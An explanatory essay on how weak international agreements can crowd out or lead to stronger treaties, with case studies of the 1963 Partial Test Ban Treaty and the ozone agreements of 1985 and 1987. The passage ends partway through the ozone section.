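# How easy international agreements can crowd out hard ones

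## What it means for an easy agreement to crowd out a hard one

International agreements vary widely in strength. Some treaties oblige countries to destroy weapons or cut emissions, and back those obligations with inspections, reports or penalties. Other agreements are declarations of principle, voluntary pledges, or forums where officials talk. When negotiators cannot get a demanding treaty, they often settle for a modest agreement. Many people who study or practise diplomacy expect the modest agreement to lead to a stronger one, but others suspect that it takes the stronger one's place. The argument has come up over nuclear testing, the ozone layer, forests, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

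A hard agreement requires burdensome changes in behaviour and has some means of checking or enforcing them. An easy agreement requires little beyond what the parties would do anyway, or carries no obligation. Crowding out happens when an easy agreement makes a hard one less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been. An easy agreement that makes a hard one more likely, sooner or stronger is a stepping stone. Both descriptions depend on what would have happened without the easy agreement. If governments adopt a weak declaration and then go thirty years without a treaty, the declaration may have blocked the treaty, or the treaty may never have had a chance.

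### Legal force and depth

Lawyers often classify international agreements by whether they are legally binding. Soft law usually means written international commitments that are not legally binding or are too vague to enforce. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale based on three things: whether the text creates a legal obligation, how precise its rules are, and whether it authorizes a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. On that scale, a legally binding treaty can still be soft if its wording lets each government decide what to do, or if no third party has the authority to judge what governments do.

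Depth measures how much a government has to change, which none of these components does. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define it as how far an agreement moves the parties from what they would have done without it. They admit that this definition is crude in practice. An analyst has to estimate what the parties would have done, either from the state of affairs at signing or from the trend in the years before.

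A binding treaty can be very shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, but it let both sides more or less carry on with what they were doing. Downs and colleagues point out that the United States had no such launchers under construction at the time, the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building, and both could add missiles on submarines.

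Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, recall that President Carter signed its successor, SALT II, in 1979 but did not pursue ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration then disavowed any legal duty under it, but announced that the United States would keep to its terms as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries followed the rules for several years. The rules required real cuts in launchers and bombers, so on that point the non-binding text required more than its binding predecessor. The overall sacrifice was still small, since Downs and colleagues estimate that SALT II left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Each side complied because it knew that if it stopped, the other would too. Obligation in the definition of an easy agreement therefore has to include political commitments of this kind, which other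 parties monitor and respond to. A non-binding text is a hard agreement if it requires its parties to give something up and they check on one another.

Governments also have legitimate reasons to avoid making agreements legally binding. Guzman and Meyer argue that when a state breaks a binding promise, the retaliation and damage to its reputation hurt it without giving anyone else a matching gain. If violations are likely anyway, the parties may do better with a promise that does less damage when broken. According to Shaffer and Pollack, defenders of soft law go further and argue that states will promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. A lack of legal force is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that governments were evading a serious commitment.

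### Why good compliance proves little

An agreement can't be judged only by whether countries keep it. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had found that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. These scholars attributed violations mostly to ambiguous wording, lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They argued that technical help, transparency and better ways of settling disputes remedy violations more reliably than punishment.

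Downs and colleagues accept most of the finding but reject the lesson drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that the treaty requires little. The paper gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She counts few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rehearses less can pick easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and her count of mistakes doesn't measure how hard the music is.

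The formal argument is a repeated prisoners' dilemma about tariffs. Two countries gain if both cut tariffs, but in any one period each gains more by raising its own while the other keeps its word. Only the threat of a return to high tariffs stops them. Downs and colleagues start from tariffs of 100% on each side and ask how long the threatened punishment must last to sustain each possible cut. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assume, but deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty.

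So a shallow agreement's good record is little evidence of how a deep one would fare with equally weak enforcement. This matters for crowding out because governments can cite that record as a reason to leave enforcement out of the next agreement too.

Compliance can also understate an agreement's effect, so frequent breaches do not show that the agreement had none. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) distinguishes compliance, or whether conduct meets the legal standard, from effectiveness, or whether the rule changed the conduct. Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was easy to meet because the protocol counted reductions from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so compliance was high but the effect was small. By contrast, a government that ratifies a human rights treaty may keep violating it and still behave better than it would have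 otherwise, particularly if local campaigners and independent courts can use the treaty against it.

### Four ways it can happen

Shaffer and Pollack point out that legal texts are not actors. When scholars write that soft law undermines hard law, they mean that a government or other body used soft law for that purpose, or that people behaved differently because of it. Crowding out can happen in four main ways, each with its own actors and motives.

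Lowest-common-denominator lock-in begins with the most reluctant party to a negotiation. If the others want its signature and decisions need everyone's consent, it can hold out until they weaken the text. The political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", which Hovi and Sprinz discuss in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, holds that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit of international collaboration. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution, whose negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping; pollution went on rising. A weak text is then hard to strengthen because, as Hohnerlein observes in *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy*, amendments need a new consensus of the parties, which gives the same reluctant government a veto. Hovi and Sprinz note exceptions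 to this pattern, since some international bodies vote by majority and the alternative when talks fail is often not a free-for-all. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that keen states can also set up a deep agreement among themselves and admit others in order of enthusiasm, which eases the usual trade-off between wide membership and depth.

Pressure relief works by reducing the public's demand for action at home. A minister under pressure to act wants a visible accomplishment, and a signing ceremony provides one even if the agreement requires little beyond what governments would have done anyway. Voters and journalists seldom have time to check this, so they conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. Campaign groups then find it harder to raise money and attention, and a government that would have suffered politically for inaction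 no longer does. An extreme version is what the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls an empty institution, a body or agreement whose rules exclude making or carrying out policy. The mechanism is plausible, but the legal literature offers little direct support for it. The closest support in Shaffer and Pollack's survey is a complaint by the lawyer Jan Klabbers that soft law can provide a smokescreen for the exercise of administrative power, which concerns accountability more than public demand. Testing whether voters really do demand less action is a matter for experiments.

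Forum proliferation means a growing number of overlapping bodies work on one problem, which lets parties choose the least demanding one. Shaffer and Pollack describe how governments that dislike where a negotiation is heading go "forum shopping". They compare bodies by membership, voting rules, subject matter and whether trade, environment or farm ministries send the delegates, then take the issue where they expect to win. They may also write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another, to change how people read the second. Powerful states are especially good at this. New bodies are also easy to set up when they need no treaty. An article published by E-International Relations groups several informal types of organisation as "low-cost institutions" and treats their spread as a change in global governance in its own right. More bodies need not mean less action, but they do harm when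 a government can answer a demand for binding rules in one by pointing to a discussion in another.

Normalization of voluntary approaches is slower, and no single actor is responsible for it. Officials reuse the form of agreement they used last time. After enough rounds, voluntary arrangements come to look like the proper way to handle a problem, and anyone who proposes binding rules has to explain why this problem is special. Pledge-and-review, in which each country sets its own target and the parties periodically compare results without penalties, can become a habit of this sort. Guzman and Meyer note that the habit would look odd in business, where large firms rarely leave an important final contract unenforceable, while states do so routinely. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) find that in the United States, non-binding agreements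 increasingly overshadow both treaties and the executive agreements that presidents make without the Senate's treaty procedure. This finding is consistent with normalization, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that ratification became harder and officials avoided it.

### Stepping stones and antagonists

There is a strong case for taking the easy agreement first. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that governments sometimes jump straight to a high level of cooperation but more typically advance through intermediate steps, such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few countries. They do so because at the outset a government may not know how serious the problem is, whether the others can deliver, or how its own public will react. A limited commitment lets it go only as far as it is comfortable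 and gives it a chance to find out before it promises more. In Shaffer and Pollack's summary, governments can take three routes: sign a general framework treaty and add precise duties later, begin with a small group and widen it, or start with a non-binding text and turn it into law.

Abbott and Snidal themselves supply a limit to this theory. In a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote, they write that soft law is sometimes meant as a way station but that "often it is preferable on its own terms". An easy agreement that its makers regard as the end goal will not lead to a harder one unless somebody changes their mind.

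Shaffer and Pollack object that scholars who describe hard and soft law as partners have mostly assumed that states want the same thing and fear only being cheated. States often want different things. The standard illustration is a couple who would both rather go on holiday together than apart, but one wants the mountains and the other the beach. Likewise, states may all prefer a common food standard to none, but each may want its own standard to be the common one. A government that is losing the argument in one body then has reason to promote a rival text, and it can use a soft one if it lacks the support for anything stronger. Shaffer and Pollack call hard and soft law antagonists when they are used this way, and their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods.

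They expect soft law to prepare or fill in hard law, much as Abbott and Snidal suppose, when governments disagree little over who bears the costs and who collects the gains, and a single body handles the subject. Agreement between powerful players, above all the United States and the European Union, makes this more likely. Antagonism is likely when the disagreement is sharp and several bodies overlap, since the losers have both a motive to seek different rules and another body in which to seek them. When the disagreement is sharp but there is only one body, the losers have the motive but little opportunity, because most international organisations decide by consensus and any state that likes the existing rule can block a competing one. When several bodies overlap but governments disagree little, the problem is mainly coordination.

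Most of this argument concerns soft law that governments write to counter hard law already in force. Crowding out usually concerns a treaty that does not exist yet, so the argument applies somewhat less directly. The motive is largely the same, because a government that expects to lose from a binding treaty has as much reason to offer a declaration before the treaty as after it. But the declaration also attracts governments that sincerely want a stronger agreement and cannot get one, and their signatures do not distinguish them from governments trying to avoid a treaty.

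### When some crowding out is worth accepting

Suppose the worst suspicion is right and an easy agreement does reduce the chance of a hard one. It may still be worth having. Take a hard agreement worth 100, in whatever unit measures the benefit, with a 20% chance of success. If governments hold out for it, the expected value is 20. Now suppose that they first sign an easy agreement worth 10, which the hard one replaces if it ever comes, and write *p* for the new chance of the hard one. The expected value becomes

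100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*.

This equals 20 when *p* is one ninth, or about 11%.

| Chance of the hard agreement after the easy one | Expected value | Compared with holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | +17 |
| 20% | 28 | +8 |
| 15% | 23.5 | +3.5 |
| 11.1% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 14.5 | −5.5 |
| 0% | 10 | −10 |

The easy agreement can crowd out the hard one substantially, cutting its chance from 20% to 12%, and still leave the world slightly better off. Delaying or weakening the hard agreement affects the calculation similarly. If the chance stays at 20% but the eventual treaty is weaker, the world breaks even if that treaty is worth 60 instead of 100.

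The answer depends on the numbers. If the hard agreement had started with a 50% chance, the break-even point would be about 44%, so a fall of six percentage points would make the easy agreement a mistake. If it had started with a 5% chance, the easy agreement would be worthwhile even if it eliminated that chance, because its value of 10 exceeds the hard agreement's expected value of 5. And if the easy agreement has no depth and no other benefit, any crowding out is a net loss. Negotiators who defend a modest text as better than nothing are therefore making a claim about its depth, and they should provide some evidence for it.

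### Three questions for every case

The probabilities are not known in real cases, but an analyst can still ask whether a hard agreement was attainable, whether the easy one changed its chances, and if so, how.

The first question is whether the hard agreement was attainable, because easy agreements are often made where hard ones are already in trouble. Shaffer and Pollack cite a study of trade, environmental and social standards whose editors, John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, concluded that soft law tends to appear when talks on binding rules have failed. In such cases, the failure to reach a treaty led to the declaration, rather than the reverse. Better evidence that a treaty was attainable would be a draft text with serious backing, or signs that a government able to block it was wavering.

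It is harder to show that an easy agreement changed the chances of a hard one, because the order of events is not enough to establish this. Downs and colleagues give the example of oil discharges from tankers. From 1954 governments limited what ships could release at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Compliance became almost perfect. The twenty-four years under the weak rule may have taught governments what would work, or the rule may have reduced the pressure on them to look for a better one. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what governments were prepared to accept in, say, 1960, and whether the existing rule was the reason they did not go further.

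A claim that an easy agreement crowded out a hard one needs a mechanism. Someone must have weakened a text and later refused to reopen it, stopped demanding action, moved the talks elsewhere, or turned down binding rules because voluntary ones had become customary. If the record shows no one doing any of these things, the only evidence for the claim is the order of events.

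## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had spent most of the previous five years negotiating a ban on all tests, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Critics have long argued that the partial ban took the place of the full one, mainly by calming the public that had demanded it.

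The treaty is only partly an easy agreement. It was legally binding, and it ended a practice that had spread fallout, the radioactive debris of explosions, around the world. It therefore had real depth on fallout but much less on weapons development, because laboratories could move most of their tests underground.

### The dispute over inspections

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protest groups formed in several countries. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Eisenhower that the political losses from further testing would outweigh "the slight military gains", as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear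 weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023). In late 1958 all three governments stopped testing and opened talks on a permanent ban.

Underground tests were the obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests, because seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs meeting in Geneva proposed about 170 control posts, which they expected to detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors. The United States wanted 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of such tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over every visit, then offered a small fixed number.

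The table combines the offers that Burr and Montford record with those in Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| 1961 | 12–20 | none, from November |
| January 1963 | 8–10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Randall Forsberg, who later launched the campaign for a nuclear freeze, came across the last pair of figures as a young typist. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" President Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

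A full ban was further off than the small gap makes it look. The negotiators also disagreed about how large an area each team could search, which countries the inspectors would come from and what kind of tremor justified a visit, according to the history of the talks published with the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the country was. In Washington the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to go on testing in every environment, and a treaty they opposed had little chance in the Senate. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number would have been enough.

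Part of the American demand also rested on a mistake. In January 1959 the United States announced that its latest underground tests showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. The Air Force office behind the analysis had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error.

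Negotiators may have had a better opportunity in the spring of 1960. By then they had agreed on the outline of a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which the parties would suspend voluntarily. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for the leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

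Western governments had proposed a ban limited to atmospheric tests in 1959, and in August 1962 they offered one covering the atmosphere, space and the sea alongside a draft of the full ban. Khrushchev rejected both. He agreed to a partial ban in the summer of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days. Each side could detect tests in the three environments with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The full ban was already deadlocked by then, so the partial treaty did not cause that deadlock. If it crowded out a full ban, it did so later, by making governments less likely to return to the subject or less able to agree.

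### What the military obtained in return

The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions, which they set out that August in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They asked for four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
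- facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards were key to that vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

This bargain could make a full ban harder to achieve even if public opinion never changed. To win ratification of the partial treaty, the administration had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a full ban would outlaw. A later president who wanted a full ban would have to end that programme and win over the laboratories that ran it. But the Joint Chiefs had opposed a full ban before they obtained any safeguards, so the bargain entrenched opposition that already existed.

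The Chiefs also worried about public opinion. Their most serious reservation was that the treaty could create "a euphoria in the West" and make the allies less willing to spend effort on defence. Disarmers likewise had reason to expect that a visible success would relax the public, but they expected it to weaken demands for disarmament rather than for military strength.

Testing continued at a steady pace. Standard tallies give these yearly totals for the two main powers:

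| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |

The historian Paul Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The table shows 229 American tests from 1964 to 1968, against 183 from 1958 to 1962. But the earlier period includes almost three years in which only France tested, and Soviet tests fell from 172 to 75 between the same two periods, so the two countries' combined total fell from 355 to 304. Before 1963 they had tested in bursts separated by that long pause. Afterwards the United States tested about 40 to 55 times every year, and some of the explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima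 bomb. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both arsenals develop by making underground tests routine.

### The decline of the protest movement

Fallout had given ordinary people a personal reason to oppose testing. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that collects in bone, began to show up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, looked anxiously at a young girl. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause in testing to continue. Once the tests moved underground, parents no longer had to worry about fallout in milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank remarked in 1967 that people scarcely thought about missiles because they could not see, feel, taste or smell them.

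Public interest dropped steeply. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had once attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

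The polls are weak evidence of the treaty's effect because they were taken six years apart, with crises over Berlin and Cuba and then a thaw in between. People may have worried less because war had become less likely, and Boyer grants that their relief had some rational basis. The end of the Student Peace Union is better evidence because it came almost a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965.

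Cases where people cited the treaty as a reason to turn to other things are even better evidence. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the decade's main radical student group, did so in its 1963 manifesto. It pointed to the treaty and other early steps as signs that the Kennedy administration understood the need to avoid nuclear war, and chose to concentrate on American intervention abroad and poverty at home. Several of its leaders had come from the campaign against testing. In Britain, the Conservatives fought the 1964 election with a poster of a lolling protester holding the sign of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), captioned "meanwhile the Conservatives have signed the Test Ban Treaty". Shaw (2025), in *The campaign and the new movements, 1964–79*, describes the poster as part of a largely unsuccessful attempt to make defence an election issue.

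Wittner, who has written several histories of the movement, attributes much of its decline after 1963 to the treaty. His encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* says the movement faded largely because it had succeeded, and many activists felt they could go back to private life. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, he adds that some were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

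Some groups began to decline before 1963, and in some countries protest grew after the treaty. SANE had about 25,000 members at its height, but many left after a senator accused it in 1960 of harbouring communists, according to EBSCO's account of the group. *CND 1958-65*, a partisan pamphlet, dates the British movement's loss of urgency from 1961. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, a 1998 chapter on the campaign's collapse, estimates that the Easter marches against nuclear weapons grew from 200,000 people in thirteen countries in 1962 to half a million in twenty countries in 1964. In West Germany, by Nehring's figures, the marches grew from about 23,000 people in 1961 to more than 100,000 in 1964. These marches should have shrunk if the treaty's signing had satisfied the public in general.

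Vietnam then drew most of the remaining attention. Students at the University of Wisconsin who had organized against nuclear testing switched to a Vietnam protest as early as autumn 1963. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine of an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked Americans for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. Boyer also blames the decline in attention on enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power and a theory of deterrence that made large arsenals sound safe.

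There is therefore good evidence that pressure relief was one cause of the American decline, but only weak evidence that it was the main cause of the decline worldwide. Unlike a survey experiment, the historical record cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of the thaw. Continued fear of fallout also probably would not have led to a full ban. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors and was enough for people who mainly wanted milk free of fallout. If governments had rejected the partial treaty in 1963 to hold out for more, the public might well have pushed them to accept it.

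### The full ban after 1963

In the preamble to the partial treaty, the parties said that they sought an end to all nuclear tests "for all time" and were determined to keep negotiating. Progress was slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and talks on a full ban failed later that decade.

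The protests later resumed, and nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. Polls found that at least 70% of Americans supported a freeze on the arms race. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one. *Nuclear Protest Movements* credits the campaign with helping to bring the Reagan administration back to arms control, and a treaty removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe followed. There was still no full test ban, although public pressure was at least as great as it had been before 1963, so a lack of public pressure cannot have been the only obstacle between 1963 and the revival of the protests.

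The partial treaty's own rules became another obstacle to a full ban. A majority of the parties can amend the treaty, but that majority must include all three original parties, so each of them has a veto. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed an amendment to extend the ban to underground tests. Enough governments supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States told all participants that it would block any such change. This resembles lowest-common-denominator lock-in, but the veto mattered less than it might have, because the Bush administration considered some testing necessary for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons. No amendment procedure could have made it stop testing.

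The end of the Cold War did more to limit testing than the campaigns had. The main nuclear powers stopped testing in the early to mid-1990s, and in 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. By then seismologists could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability, yet opponents still said nobody could verify the treaty. Supporters again offered the Senate a set of safeguards, and the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* traces the practice to the Joint Chiefs' demands of 1963.

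The comprehensive treaty is still not in force thirty years after its signing, because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The partial treaty remains the only global test ban in force.

### Fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons

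The partial treaty had its own benefits to weigh against any lost chance of a full ban. The three signatories never again tested in the atmosphere. A 2001 government study, which Burr and Montford cite, tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. China and France refused to sign, and China held 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, while France held 50 in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Even so, the treaty brought a large and immediate gain, and holding out for a full ban would have put that gain at risk. The physicist Bernard Feld, who called the treaty "an arms-control disaster", acknowledged that it might have been an "ecological blessing".

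The treaty may also have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and sixty years later only nine did. Wittner argues that the treaty showed arms control was feasible and so opened the way to later agreements, beginning with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In February 1963, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had similarly advised that a test ban would do little by itself to stop new nuclear powers, but would significantly improve the chances of other measures that might. The preamble to the 1968 treaty recalls the 1963 treaty's promise to seek an end to all tests, which supports the connection.

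The same advisers wrongly expected a ban to put pressure on France and China to stop testing early, so their forecast deserves only modest weight. Washington and Moscow also had their own reasons to want a non-proliferation treaty. The Soviet government feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the Americans feared a nuclear-armed China. Their diplomats were already discussing this common interest in August 1962, a year before the partial ban. The partial ban probably made the next negotiation easier by improving relations between the two governments, but they might have reached the 1968 agreement without it.

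## The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of an easy agreement that led to a hard one. In March 1985 a conference in Vienna adopted the Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required almost nothing of its parties. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of a valuable group of chemicals, and within five years they had agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. Negotiators on other environmental problems have since copied this sequence of a general framework convention followed by protocols with specific duties.

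The ozone layer in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were drifting up to it intact, then breaking down and releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone. CFCs are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. For more than a decade the argument rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, because nobody had measured a loss of ozone that CFCs had clearly caused.

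### The Vienna Convention and its resolution

The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (United Nations Environment Programme, 1985) was a binding treaty with hardly any depth. Its main duty is to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer. It specifies none, and most of the text concerns research, monitoring and the exchange of information. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect ozone. Sixteen countries, including Britain, France and Canada, recorded their regret that the convention had no compulsory way to settle disputes.

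Negotiators had also been drafting a protocol on CFCs but had not finished it. In a separate resolution, the conference asked UNEP's executive director to convene a working group to continue the draft, and authorized another diplomatic conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987". The protocol was to control world production, emissions and use of CFCs. The conference also called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and urged governments to limit their own emissions in the meantime. Japan declared that any decision to continue should wait for a scientific committee's findings, and that each country should choose its own controls. The other delegations went ahead, and the negotiators met the 1987 target.

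In the short run this resolution mattered more than the convention. The convention did not enter into force until 22 September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol, so it bound nobody during the talks. The resolution had already given the diplomats a working group, a subject and a target year, which they could use without waiting for ratification.

### What the Montreal Protocol required

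UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds for fighting fires. It limited each industrial country's yearly consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, to a share of its 1986 level:

| Chemicals | Starting | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | mid-1989 | 100% |
| CFCs | July 1993 | 80% |
| CFCs | July 1998 | 50% |
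| Halons | 1992 | 100% |

The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted against it. Governments that wanted to stop at 80% therefore had to win that vote.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting their trade with members. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, for a later import ban, and consider a ban on goods made with them. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption, so those exports counted against its own allowance. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it met the protocol's limits. These measures supplied some of the enforcement that Downs and colleagues expect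 a deep agreement to need.

The parties could tighten the limits without a new treaty. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could impose deeper or faster cuts in the chemicals already covered. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after formal notice. No single government could veto a change the way the United States had blocked an extension of the 1963 test ban. DeSombre (2000) stresses in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* how unusual this procedure was, since states normally have to ratify a change or can opt out of it. Adding new chemicals still required amendments, which bound only the countries that ratified them.

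The parties used both procedures within a few years. They replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. They also extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than ninety, according to the chief American negotiator's testimony to the US Senate (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

Developing countries had less reason to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but only a general promise of financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay for equipment, new chemicals and expertise, and in 1992 they made it permanent. DeSombre points out that much of the money went to companies in industrial countries, which gave those companies a commercial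 interest in the treaty too. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the protocol. UNEP expects the Antarctic ozone hole to close by 2066 if countries keep to the controls (*Whatever Happened to the Hole in the Ozone Layer?*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2025).

### Why a hard agreement followed

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. The timing fits poorly with the most familiar explanation for the protocol, which is that this "ozone hole" prompted it. Benedick says most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because the models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. An expedition was still gathering the decisive measurements in Antarctica while diplomats finished the text in Montreal. It announced preliminary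 results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and that CFCs and halons were to blame.

These findings explain the later phase-out much better than they explain the original 50% cut. The ozone hole probably did make some governments more willing to act in 1987. Benedick presents the treaty as a triumph of foresight, so he has some reason to play down the hole's influence.

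Strong public demand does not explain the protocol either. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*.

The threat of American legislation has better support. A 1987 government memo published by the National Security Archive lists the pressures on the US delegation. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50%, and bills in both houses would have cut CFCs by up to 95% without waiting for other countries. A court case could also have forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate alone if the talks failed. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had allowed the agency to act on a reasonable expectation of harm, without proof. DeSombre argues that American companies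 preferred one set of international rules to stricter rules that applied only to them. Their main lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened.

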